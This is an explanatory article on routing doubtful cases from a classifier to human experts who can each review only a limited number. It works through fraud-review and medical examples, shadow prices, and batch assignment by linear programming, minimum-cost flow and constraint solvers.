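# Assigning Cases to Teams of Human Experts with Limited Capacity

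## Referring cases to a team when each member has limited time

Many organisations let a statistical model decide routine cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. Banks do this with applications for new accounts, and hospitals with medical scans. Each person can review only a limited number of cases a day, so the organisation must choose which cases to refer and who should review each one. Research on this problem uses machine learning to estimate who would be right about a case, and operations research to allocate people's time.

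Suppose a bank receives 1,000 account applications on a Monday, and a screening model scores each one for fraud risk. The bank automatically accepts the 920 with the lowest scores and flags the other 80 for review as alerts. Three analysts are available to decide whether to accept or reject each one, and either decision can be a mistake. A fraudster who gets an account costs the bank money. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) point out in *FiFAR*, a collection of simulated fraud reviews, that an honest applicant whom the bank rejects may be left without an account or access to credit. In the ordinary arrangement they describe, the bank assigns alerts to its analysts at random.

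Handing out alerts at random makes no use of what the bank knows about its staff. One analyst may be quick to recognise a stolen identity but mediocre at everything else. Some alerts may not need a person, because a model, called the classifier, can decide them well enough. Deferral means passing a case from the classifier to a human expert, who then decides it. "Expert" here means any member of the reviewing team, however skilled.

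### The best rule when time is unlimited

To use deferral well, the bank needs to estimate how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right about each alert. The classifier's output gives its chance of being right. If it puts the probability of fraud at 0.1 and accepts, it should be right nine times in ten. For the analysts, the bank needs an expertise model, which estimates how likely a given expert is to decide a given case correctly. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) train a single expertise model for a whole team. Its inputs are the features of the case and a label for the expert. It learns from past cases that each carry only one expert's decision, which is the kind of record a working review team produces.

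If a system estimates a 0.7 probability that an expert will be right, the expert should be right on 70% of very similar cases. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) calls such estimates calibrated and shows that deferral systems can easily fail to produce them. With one common training method, the estimated "probability" can rise above 1, and an error in the estimate for one expert is likely to spread to the estimates for the others. An alternative method models each expert separately and keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, though the paper reports trade-offs between the two methods in practice.

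Given the true probabilities, the best rule is short. If the classifier is more likely to be right than every expert, it decides. Otherwise the case goes to the expert with the highest probability of being right. Three of Monday's alerts might look like this:

| Alert | Classifier | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Classifier |
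| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.70 | Analyst B |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.82 | Analyst C |

The expected number of correct decisions is 0.90 + 0.88 + 0.82 = 2.60 out of three, compared with 2.40 for Analyst A alone and 2.05 for the classifier alone. Analyst A has the best average of the four but receives no alerts, because another team member is better on each one. Similar differences occur in real data. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) compared two language models on multiple-choice questions. One answered 47% correctly and the other 32%, yet the weaker model did better on college chemistry.

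The rule is optimal because the expected total is a sum with one term per case, and as long as time is unlimited, the choice for one case does not affect the options for the others. Making each term as large as possible therefore makes the sum as large as possible.

This form of the rule treats all errors alike, which a bank would not want. In the data that Alves and colleagues used in 2024, 1.1% of applications were fraudulent, so a bank that accepted every application would be right 98.9% of the time and catch no fraud. The bank can instead assign a misclassification cost to each kind of error and give every case to whoever has the lowest expected cost. The same argument about the sum still applies.

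If Analyst A is replaced by a veteran whose chances on the three alerts are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, all three go to the veteran. If the veteran has the highest chance on every alert, all 80 go to the veteran, and Analysts B and C have nothing to do. Alves and colleagues raise this objection, and Wu and colleagues make the same point about radiology, where a hospital cannot send every scan to its most senior radiologist because of fatigue and burnout.

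Sending each alert to the best person for it can overload someone even when no one on the team is best at everything. If the veteran can review 20 alerts a day and is the best choice for 40, the rule assigns 20 too many. It also doesn't show which 20 to send to others, because it names the best person for each alert without ranking the alerts by how much each one needs that person.

### A table of who can take how many cases

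A capacity limit is the largest number of cases an expert can review in a period. In *FiFAR*, Alves and colleagues define this limit in two parts, and the 2024 paper reuses their definition.

Each case *i* has a label *b*ᵢ for its batch, which is the set of cases that the bank assigns together within one period, such as a working day. A table *H* has a row for each batch and a column for each expert. The entry *H*(*b*, *j*) is the number of cases that expert *j* can take in batch *b*, a whole number that may be zero. An assignment respects the limits if it gives each expert *j* at most *H*(*b*, *j*) cases from every batch *b*. The classifier needs no column because, for practical purposes, it can decide any number of cases.

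For the bank, the first three days of the week could look like this:

| Batch | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C | Slots in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

A capacity of zero on Tuesday is enough to record that Analyst B is away. Analyst C works a half day on Wednesday. With 80 alerts each day, the classifier has to decide at least 20 on Monday and at least 40 on Tuesday, even if an analyst would have done better on every one of them.

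The length of the period a limit covers matters as much as the number. In a month of 20 working days, limits of 20 cases a day and 400 cases a month allow the same total. But if the table has a single row for the month, with 400 in the veteran's column, the bank can send the veteran all 80 alerts on each of the first five days and none on the remaining fifteen. This assignment meets the monthly limit but gives the veteran four times the daily limit on each of those five days. A limit of 20 cases a day would prevent this and still keep the veteran within 400 for the month.

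Daily rows are therefore the stricter limit, but they can waste capacity. If only 12 alerts come in on a quiet Thursday, at least eight of the veteran's slots go unused, and the bank cannot carry them over to a hard Friday as it could with a monthly row. The right table depends on what limits the analyst. Daily rows are right if the limit is the number of hours in the day, while a monthly row is right if the analyst has a contract for 400 reviews a month and can do them at any time.

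Rosters also change after the bank has trained its models. Alves and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that a usable method must accept capacity limits when it assigns cases. Among earlier methods for several experts, they found only one that controlled the number of deferrals, through a fixed penalty for using each expert. That penalty does not change when an expert is on leave, but setting the expert's capacity to zero in the table takes effect that morning.

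Absences also affect the classifier. Many deferral methods train the classifier jointly with the part of the system that decides which cases to defer, so that the classifier specialises in the cases it will keep. When an analyst is absent, some of the cases meant for people go to the classifier, which has learned least about those cases. Alves and colleagues therefore train the classifier separately, on all cases. This makes it less specialised but able to stand in for a missing analyst.

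### Where the problem came from

The oldest relevant idea is the reject option, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970. It lets a model decline to decide when it is unsure. In the usual version, every declined case carries the same penalty, whoever handles it afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed penalty with the loss that the person downstream would incur on that case, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older method is the special case in which the person does equally well on every case.

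Their example is a model that detects melanoma but performs badly on the non-pigmented kind. Under the reject option, it passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence, and the doctor's time is better spent elsewhere. The setting has one model and one decision-maker, with no limit on how many cases the decision-maker receives. A constant penalty per deferral can discourage referrals, but it does not guarantee that there will be at most 20.

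Two papers from 2019 set a limit on total human effort rather than on each person's. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (2019) deals with predicting numerical values and allows at most *n* cases to go to humans. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) start from a budget of *B* units of human effort, where a unit might be one doctor looking at one image. They choose which cases the algorithm handles alone and how many units each of the other cases receives.

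They tested the idea on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from sending doctors the images on which the algorithm did badly. The rest came from the time saved on the other images, which let several doctors look at each difficult one. The result is good evidence that human effort is worth rationing even where the algorithm is better on average. But it shows little about teams, because the budget *B* limits only the doctors' total time, so a plan could stay within it and still give a single doctor all the work.

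*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) introduced deferral to individual experts. One simulation used three groups of cases and two artificial experts, each reliable on one group and guessing on the others. A classifier alone got about 67% of cases right. The paper's system learned which expert to trust on each group and got every case right, or 91% when it could consult only one decision-maker per case.

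They also warned that if one expert is more accurate than the rest, the system can learn to favour that expert on every case, which creates "a disproportionate load". To keep the system from relying on any one expert, they left out each expert's decisions at random during training. That tends to even out the work, but it sets no maximum. They also offered a version that limits how many experts look at a single case, but not how many cases a single expert looks at. Verma and colleagues then gave deferral to several experts a firmer statistical basis, but their methods still aim for the unlimited rule.

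*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explicitly criticized existing methods for ignoring limits on human capacity. Three of its four authors worked at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud-detection software, and its running example is online payments, where people review perhaps 5% of the thousands of purchases made each day. The paper also identified other problems. Learning to defer needed a decision from every expert on every training case, but having all *n* analysts on a team review the same alerts would cut the team's capacity by a factor of *n*. Existing methods also had no good way to handle unobserved outcomes, such as whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, and could not keep up with fraudsters who change tactics.

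Leitão and colleagues argued that when experts have limited time, the best decision-maker for a case may be the wrong choice. An analyst who is better than everyone else at everything should ideally see only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err. Leitão and colleagues allowed that always choosing the best decision-maker may be acceptable where hiring is fully flexible, as on Amazon's crowdwork marketplace Mechanical Turk, but a salaried team of analysts lacks that flexibility.

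If the bank keeps the old rule and only stops assigning alerts to analysts who are full, it can use up its best analyst's time on easy alerts, as Leitão (2023) explains in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, a plain-language summary of the critique. The bank would take the alerts in order and give each to the best analyst who still had room. On Monday the veteran's 20 slots would go to the first 20 alerts, however easy, and none would be left if the 21st was difficult.

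Much of the work that followed came from the same company. When Alves and colleagues looked for methods to compare on *FiFAR* in 2023, they found none that could handle a separate limit for each expert, so they built their own. The batch-by-batch table therefore comes largely from fraud review, where alerts arrive in large numbers and staff work fixed shifts. Wu and colleagues instead give each person or model a target share of all cases over the long run. Their best rule subtracts a penalty for scarce time, called the shadow price, from each one's chance of being right.

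## How a limit changes which expert should take a case

When Analyst A can take only a few alerts, assigning one to A leaves one less slot for the others, so the best analyst for each alert depends on the other alerts in the batch.

### Four cases, two analysts and a classifier

Take a batch of four cases with these chances of a correct decision:

| Case | Analyst A | Analyst B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
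| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

A is the best choice for every case, so with unlimited time A would take all four and make an expected 3.49 correct decisions. Suppose instead that A and B can each review only one case, and the classifier has to decide the other two.

If A takes case 1, where A is most likely to be right, the total is at most 3.08. B can then add little, because B is only 0.05 better than the classifier on cases 2 and 3, and worse on case 4. Greedy assignment also gets 3.08 if it takes the cases in order.

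The best total is 3.33, with B on case 1, A on case 2 and the classifier on the rest. A does not get the case A is best at. Compared with the classifier, A adds 0.35 on either case, while B adds 0.30 on case 1 but only 0.05 on case 2. So B should take case 1, where B is nearly as good as A, and A should take case 2, where B would add little.

If A gets a second slot, A takes cases 1 and 2, B moves from case 1 to case 3, and the total rises to 3.43. B's abilities and limit are the same as before, but B should now take a different case because A has more time. Leaving B on case 1 and giving A cases 2 and 3 would be almost as good, with a total of 3.42.

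The table below continues the exercise, keeping B at one slot throughout:

| Slots for A | A takes | B takes | Classifier takes | Total | Gain from the last slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2.98 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 3.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.43 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4 | 3.47 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none | 3.49 | 0.02 |

Each extra slot for A is worth less than the one before. With three slots for A, the bank does best to leave B idle, because giving B any case lowers the total.

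Courts face the same trade-off when they assign cases to mediators. *SMaRT* (2026), which describes an assignment system for the Kenyan judiciary, gives the example of a mediator who is the first choice for one group of cases but is also needed for another. Sending a case from the first group to a different mediator keeps this mediator free for the second group, but makes an agreement in that case less likely.

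### A charge for each expert's time

Comparing every possible assignment is easy for four cases and hopeless for 80. Wu and colleagues give a theorem that replaces the comparison with a short rule. They use the word "agent" for anyone who can decide a case, whether a person or a model. Each decision earns a reward, which here is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so an agent's expected reward on a case is the agent's chance of being right. (A bank that cares about costs can use minus the expected cost instead, and the prices below will then be in money.)

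Write *μ*ₐ(*x*) for the expected reward of agent *a* on a case with features *x*. Each agent must receive a long-run share *α*ₐ of all cases, and the shares add up to 1. The theorem states that there are constants *λ*ₐ, one for each agent, such that the best policy sends case *x* to the agent with the largest value of

*μ*ₐ(*x*) − *λ*ₐ.

The constant *λ*ₐ is the agent's shadow price. It is the same for every case, so a bank that knows the shadow prices can again assign each case separately.

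The four cases have hard limits rather than long-run shares, but the same rule works. With prices of 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for the classifier, the adjusted scores are:

| Case | A, less 0.20 | B, less 0.10 | Classifier | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | A |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Classifier |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.78 | Classifier |

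This is the assignment that totals 3.33. On case 3, A is better than the classifier by 0.09, which is less than the charge of 0.20, so A does not take the case.

We can also use the prices to prove that no other assignment has a higher total. The total of any assignment equals its adjusted scores plus the charges it incurs. The adjusted scores add up to at most the sum of the highest adjusted score in each row, 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.78 = 3.03. The charges add up to at most 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, because each analyst has one slot. So no assignment within the limits can total more than 3.33.

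The general form of this argument is a standard result in optimisation. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (2023) describes it in terms of people buying objects at given prices. If each person gets the object that offers them the most profit, the assignment has the highest possible total value.

Other prices also give an upper bound on the total, but a looser one. With all prices at zero the bound is 3.49, and with a price of 0.50 for each analyst it is 3.68. The right prices give the lowest bound, so finding them is a minimisation problem.

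Wu and colleagues use a similar argument for a long stream of cases. They start with a policy's expected reward and subtract, for each agent, *λ*ₐ times the amount by which the agent's share of cases exceeds the required share *α*ₐ. This subtracts nothing if the policy meets the required shares. The resulting expression equals the average adjusted reward (reward minus *λ*ₐ) plus the sum of *λ*ₐ*α*ₐ over all agents. That sum is the same for every policy, and the average is highest when each case goes to the agent with the highest adjusted reward. So if assigning cases this way produces the required shares, no other policy with those shares has a higher expected reward.

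Wu and colleagues state without proof that such prices exist. This follows from a more general theorem in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024). The theorem covers a choice among any number of options, with any number of constraints on averages, as long as the required averages lie strictly inside the range that policies can achieve. For shares, this means that every agent's share must be above zero. Charusaie and Samadi avoid the usual proof by Lagrange multipliers, the mathematical name for such prices, because, they argue, it finds the best achievable value but identifies the best policy only under an extra condition. They also prove that every optimal policy that meets the constraints exactly has this form, apart from cases that occur with probability zero.

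A price cannot divide identical cases, because their adjusted scores are the same. Suppose 30% of all cases have the same features, A is most valuable on exactly those, and A's share is 20%. The bank has to set A's price so that A ties with the next-best agent on these cases, then send A two-thirds of them at random. If the bank must treat identical cases alike, it has to choose which groups of identical cases, of varying sizes, to fit into A's share. Charusaie and Samadi prove that this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. A daily batch avoids the difficulty because each case takes up one slot and the bank may treat two identical cases differently.

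Other prices besides 0.20 and 0.10 also work for the four cases. A's price can be from 0.10 to 0.35 and B's from 0.05 to 0.30, as long as A's is 0.05 to 0.30 higher than B's. According to *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026), Koopmans and Beckmann showed in 1957 that valid prices always exist in problems of this type, and Shapley and Shubik showed in 1972 that they form a lattice. This means that one set of valid prices has every expert's price at its lowest valid value, and another has every expert's price at its highest.

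The lowest price for each analyst, 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, is how much the total would rise if that analyst had one more slot. The highest, 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, is how much the total would fall if that analyst lost their only slot. In a large batch with many similar cases, gaining a slot and losing one change the total by almost the same amount, so the range is narrow. The lowest prices would leave A and B tied on case 1, and B and the classifier tied on case 3, so prices from the middle of the range are more convenient.

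An analyst's price depends on the cases and on the limits of everyone available, so it can change from day to day. If B is away, A's price on these four cases rises from 0.10 to 0.35, because that is what a second slot for A would then be worth. The prices in the theorem are constant because it assumes that limits apply over the long run and that cases keep coming from the same mix. A bank with daily limits needs new prices for each batch.

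### Dividing cases between two agents

With only two agents, the policy is a single cut-off on the gap Δ(*x*), which is agent 1's expected reward on a case minus agent 2's. If agent 2 starts with every case, moving a case to agent 1 changes the total expected reward by that case's gap. An agent 1 with share *α* should therefore take the fraction *α* of cases with the largest gaps. The cut-off is *λ*₁ − *λ*₂.

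Wu and colleagues illustrate this with their two language models. The stronger model did better on US foreign policy. If it could take only a quarter of the questions, it should get those at the foreign-policy end, and the weaker model should get the rest, including college chemistry.

Sometimes the limits cost nothing. Suppose agent 1 is better on 40% of cases, agent 2 is better on 50%, and they are equally good on the remaining 10%. If agent 1's share is anywhere from 40% to 50%, both agents can take every case they are better at. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the gain over assigning the same shares at random:

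(1 − *α*) × *p*₁ × (agent 1's average lead) + *α* × *p*₂ × (agent 2's average lead).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fractions of cases on which agent 1 and agent 2 are better, and each average lead covers only those cases. If *p*₁ is 0.40 with an average lead of 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.50 with an average lead of 0.10, and agent 1's share is 45%, the gain is 0.55 × 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.10, or about 0.067, which is almost seven more correct decisions per hundred cases. But if the agents are never equally good, only one division of the work sends every case to the better agent, so fixed shares usually lead to fewer correct decisions than having no limit.

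A limit can send many cases to the worse agent. In another of their examples, a single feature *x* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Agent 1 gets better as *x* rises and agent 2 gets worse in mirror image, so without limits each would take half the cases. If agent 1 can take only 30% of the cases, it takes those with *x* above 0.524. At that cut-off, agent 1 has a 0.74 chance of being right and agent 2 a 0.26 chance, which makes the price difference 0.481. The cases with *x* between 0 and 0.524, a fifth of the total, all go to agent 2, although agent 1 is better at them.

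If one agent is better on every case, that agent should still take the cases where its lead is largest. Suppose the classifier is left out of the four-case example, and A and B must take two cases each. A's chance of being right exceeds B's by 0.05, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.15 on cases 1 to 4, so A should take cases 2 and 4, even though case 4 is the one A is most likely to get wrong. The expected number of correct decisions is then 3.40, compared with 3.30 if A takes the two cases A is best at, and an average of 3.22 if the bank divides the cases at random.

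The two-agent result suggests that the bank should give its best analyst the cases where that analyst has the largest advantage over the others. Leitão and colleagues advise saving the best analyst for the hardest cases, but these may not be the same cases. A case on which every analyst can only guess is as hard as a case can be, yet assigning it to the best analyst wastes that analyst's time.

The size of A's lead over B matters only because it varies from case to case. If A were 0.10 better than B on every case, the bank would do equally well whichever half A took.

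### Upper limits and exact shares

The bank's table of capacities sets upper limits, but the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires each agent to receive an exact share. A hospital might want exact shares if its policy were that a model reads 90% of scans and a radiologist 10%. The rule for choosing an agent is the same in both settings, but its adjustment for each agent's limit or share behaves differently.

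Under an upper limit, a price is never negative, because an extra slot can stay empty and so cannot lower the best total. The price is zero if slots are left over. When A has three slots and B has one, B's slot is unused, so B's price is 0, while A's can be anything from 0.02 to 0.04. The classifier has no limit, so its price is always 0. In an extension, Wu and colleagues likewise set a price of 0 for one agent that can take any number of cases.

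An earlier result for one model and one human has this form. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, let the human take at most a fraction *b* of cases. They proved that the best policy defers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold, which is never below zero and equals zero when there is no limit. The threshold is the value of *τ* that minimises

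*τb* + the average of max(gap − *τ*, 0),

where the gap is the model's expected loss minus the human's. The first term is the charge for the human's full allowance, and the second is what deferral still gains after the charge. This is the same kind of minimisation that found the prices for the four cases.

An expert's price can be negative when that expert must take an exact share of the cases. Suppose A still has up to three slots, but the bank requires B to review exactly one case to stay in practice. The best plan now gives case 3 to B and the other three to A, for a total of 3.45, which is 0.02 less than leaving B idle. For the price rule to produce this plan, B's price must be negative, for example −0.045 with A's price at 0. The negative price acts as a bonus added to B's score, so B gets a case that A would do better.

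Charusaie and Samadi's theorem covers both exact constraints and upper limits. When a constraint must hold exactly, prices can be positive or negative. If none is negative, the same policy is also the best one under upper limits. A negative price is a sign that the bank would do better to give that agent fewer cases than the limit allows.

When every agent, including the classifier, has an exact share, only the differences between prices matter. Adding 0.10 to every price lowers all the adjusted scores equally and changes no choices. The same is true of the geometric problem in *Inverting Laguerre tessellations* (2024), which uses a weight for each cell to divide a region of space into cells of prescribed volumes. Adding a constant to all the weights leaves the cells unchanged, and fixing one weight determines the others.

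With exact shares, the bank cannot give A more cases without taking some from another agent, so a single price has no meaning by itself. The difference *λ*₁ − *λ*₂ is the rate at which the total rises as cases move from agent 2 to agent 1. Under upper limits, the classifier's price is zero, so A's price can be read by itself as the value of A's time.

### What the estimates have to get right

So far, we have assumed that the bank knows everyone's true chance of being right. In practice, it only has estimates from an expertise model, and capacity limits change which errors in those estimates are harmful.

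Without limits, errors in the estimates do no harm as long as the right agent still ranks first on each case, but with limits the sizes of the gaps between agents matter too. Suppose the bank's estimates are all correct except B's on cases 1 and 2, which are 0.70 and 0.80 when the true values are 0.90 and 0.60. The estimates still rank A, B and the classifier correctly on both cases, and B's average is right. If A's time were unlimited, A would take all four cases and the errors would be harmless. If A and B had one slot each, the bank would put A on case 1 and B on case 2, expecting a total of 3.28. The true total would be 3.08, which is 0.25 below the best possible.

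B's two errors go in opposite directions, so they cancel out on average, but a penalty can't correct both because it lowers B's score by the same amount on every case.

If the bank instead overrates A by 0.05 on every case, every plan that gives A one case looks 0.05 better than it is, so the ranking of those plans does not change. A's price rises from 0.20 to 0.25, which offsets the error. Wu and colleagues similarly observe that when the number of cases for each agent in a batch is fixed, subtracting a constant from all of one agent's scores does not change who gets which case.

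Underrating A by a constant also leaves the plan for the four cases unchanged until the error exceeds 0.35. Beyond that, A no longer seems better than the classifier on any case, and the bank leaves A's slot empty. Similarly, if the classifier's estimates are too high by the same amount on every case, the prices of A and B both fall by that amount, and the assignment stays the same for errors of up to 0.30.

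The price can offset a uniform error only while the limit binds. When A has three slots, B should be idle. If the bank overrates B by 0.05 on every case, it will give case 3 to B and move A to case 4, which lowers the true total from 3.47 to 3.45. A price of 0.05 on B's time would have prevented this, but B's slot should be spare, and a spare slot has a price of zero.

An expertise model therefore has to capture how an expert's accuracy changes from case to case. Suppose it uses only averages, 0.8725 for A and 0.7375 for B on every case. It can still identify cases 1 and 2 as the ones to defer, because the classifier is weakest there. But A's estimated lead over B is the same on both, so the estimates give no reason to prefer the plan worth 3.33 over the plan worth 3.08. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that a system that learns only each agent's average accuracy does no better in the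 long run than random assignment that keeps each agent's share of cases the same.

Errors that vary between cases can also come from treating an expert as more consistent than they are. Suppose a content platform asks experts to rate how harmful posts are on a numerical scale and measures their mistakes by squared error. An expert who rates similar posts sometimes 2 and sometimes 4, when the right answer is 3, is correct on average but off by one every time. Okati and colleagues prove that replacing the expert's actual answers with their average underestimates the loss by the variance of those answers. The underestimate is therefore largest on the posts where the expert's ratings are least consistent.

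If no estimate is off by more than *ε*, the bank's plan falls short of the best one by at most 2*ε* per case. This is because the bank chose a plan whose estimated total was at least as high as the best plan's, and each plan's estimated total is off by at most *ε* per case. When two plans are nearly equal, a small error can lead the bank to choose the worse one, but the loss is small. For example, when A has two slots, underrating A by 0.02 on case 1 is enough to change the plan, but the total falls only from 3.43 to 3.42.

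That argument assumes the prices are exactly right for the estimates, but a bank that sets a long-run price has to learn it from a sample of past cases. Charusaie and Samadi analyse errors in the estimates and the price together for a system with one constraint. Their bound on the loss shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve and the sample grows. The bound is tighter when a small change in the price noticeably changes the number of deferred cases, because the sample then determines the right price more precisely.

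## Assigning a whole batch of cases at once

Shadow prices change with each day's alerts, so a bank with daily limits solves the whole day's assignment as one problem, and the solution also gives that day's prices.

Number Monday's alerts *i* = 1 to 80 and the deciders *j* = 0 to 3, where 0 is the classifier. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the estimated chance that decider *j* is right about alert *i*. Each pair has a variable *z*ᵢⱼ, which is 1 if decider *j* gets alert *i* and 0 if not. The bank chooses these values to maximise

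Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ

subject to two rules:

- Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every alert *i*, so each alert has exactly one decider;
- Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*(*b*, *j*) for every analyst *j*, so no analyst goes over the limit for batch *b*.

Alves and colleagues use this formulation in their 2024 paper, but their equation has "arg min" where it should have "arg max". Taken literally, it would pick the plan with the fewest expected correct decisions, but they write that they are maximising correctness. They express the limits as equalities, which fix each analyst's number of cases in advance, but they also allow upper limits instead.

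Four deciders can share 80 alerts in 4⁸⁰ ways, or about 10⁴⁸, so the bank cannot search through every plan.

### What greedy assignment loses

Greedy assignment avoids the search by taking the cases in order and giving each to the best decider who still has room. The result depends on the order. In the four-case example, with one slot each for Analysts A and B, some orders give:

| Order of cases | A takes | B takes | Total |
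|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.08 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.82 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |

Swapping cases 1 and 2 in the order raises the total from 3.08 to 3.33, the best possible, with the same cases and analysts. Only three of the 24 possible orders reach 3.33, and the average over all 24 is 3.02. In the worst order, the two analysts add just 0.07 to the 2.68 the classifier would get alone.

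If the bank has the whole batch, it can choose a better order. One option is to repeatedly make the assignment with the largest remaining gain over the classifier in the table. On the four cases, A's gain is 0.35 on both case 1 and case 2, so the total is 3.08 or 3.33 depending on how the bank breaks the tie. This method always achieves at least half of the best possible gain, because each assignment can block at most two assignments from the best plan, one that used the same case and one that used the same slot, and neither had a larger gain.

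Taking cases as they come has no such guarantee, since easy early cases can use up the best analyst's slots.

Greedy assignment is still a common fallback. Alves and colleagues used it to fit an older deferral method to their capacity limits. Each case goes to the highest-scoring expert who still has capacity. Their own system beat this one in most of their fraud simulations, but the two systems also used different expertise models, so the comparison does not isolate the value of batch optimisation.

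### Why the plain problem is easy

Problems with yes-or-no variables are often hard, but this one is an exception because the bank can drop the yes-or-no requirement and lose nothing. If each *z*ᵢⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves very large linear programmes quickly. One concern is that the solution might give half of an alert to one analyst and half to another.

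Suppose A and B each take half of case 1 and half of case 2, and the classifier takes the other cases. The total is 3.205, the average of 3.08 (when A takes case 1 and B takes case 2) and 3.33 (when they swap). A plan that splits cases is an average of plans that don't, so at least one of those plans is at least as good.

The same argument works for a batch of any size. If a plan splits an alert, at least two deciders have a fraction of it. These fractions form a trail from one decider to an alert, to another decider, to another alert, and so on. The trail either returns to a decider it has already visited or runs between two deciders whose workloads are not whole numbers. Since the limits are whole numbers, both of those deciders have room to spare. The bank can therefore shift a little work along the trail, alternately adding and removing, without breaking a rule. If a shift in one direction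 lowers the total, the opposite shift raises it, so at least one direction does not make the total worse. The bank can keep shifting in that direction until a fraction or a workload becomes a whole number, then repeat the process until no fractions remain.

The table of coefficients in the two rules is totally unimodular, meaning that every square block of it has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1. Every corner of the set of allowed plans therefore has whole-number coordinates, and a linear programme always has a best solution at a corner. The simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programmes, returns a corner solution. Some other methods can return an average of several equally good plans, so the bank should ask for a corner solution.

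The argument works only if every limit is a whole number and each case uses one slot. A limit of 20.5 cases is easy to handle, because the bank can round it down to 20.

Harold Kuhn published the best-known specialized method for this problem in 1955. He named it the Hungarian method after the work of the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. Carl Gustav Jacobi had already solved the problem in the nineteenth century, in a Latin paper published in 1890, after his death. The basic Hungarian method matches one person to one job, but an analyst with 20 slots can be entered as 20 identical analysts with one slot each.

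### Flow networks and general solvers

Another fast method treats assignments as a flow through a network. Google's *Assignment as a Minimum Cost Flow Problem* explains it for users of OR-Tools, the company's free optimisation software. For the bank, 80 units of flow start at one source. A link from the source to each analyst carries at most 20 units, and the link to the classifier carries up to 80. A link from each decider to each alert carries at most one unit, at a cost of minus *p*ᵢⱼ. Each alert passes its unit to a common exit. The flow that sends all 80 units through at the lowest total cost gives the assignment with the most expected correct decisions.

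One minimum-cost flow algorithm improves a plan step by step and, unlike greedy assignment, can undo earlier choices. In the four-case example, the classifier starts with every case, for a total of 2.68. The best single change gives A either case 1 or case 2, a gain of 0.35. Suppose the algorithm gives A case 1. B could then take case 2 or case 3 from the classifier, for a gain of 0.05. Alternatively, B could take case 1 from A, which loses 0.05, and A could then take case 2 from the classifier, which gains 0.35. The algorithm compares such chains as well as single moves, so it chooses this exchange, for a net gain of 0.30 and a new total of 3.33.

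The solver takes less than a thousandth of a second on Google's example with four workers and four tasks. It works with whole-number costs, so a bank would multiply its probabilities by, say, a million and round them. The network can also include some extra rules. A second example divides six workers into two teams and requires each team to do two of the four tasks. A bank could similarly limit the number of cases for a whole shift, as well as for each analyst, by passing the shift's flow through one more link.

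Google says this method is often faster than its general solvers, but recommends the general ones in most cases because they can handle more kinds of problem. One general solver uses mixed-integer programming, which solves the linear programme first and then deals with any fractions in the solution. The other, CP-SAT, searches directly over whole-number choices, rules out those that would break a constraint, and uses failed attempts to narrow the rest of the search. Google's *Solving an Assignment Problem* applies both to an example with five workers and four tasks, so one worker gets no task.

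Alves and colleagues chose CP-SAT. With limits only on the number of cases, a flow or linear-programming solver would also have found the best plan. CP-SAT makes more sense if the bank expects to add rules later.

Some rules are easy to add to any method. For example, Alves and colleagues worry that a skilled analyst who always gets the hardest alerts will look worse in performance reviews than colleagues who get easy ones. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some alerts at random, which would also provide fresh data for retraining. The bank can make these random assignments first, subtract them from each analyst's limit, and optimise the rest.

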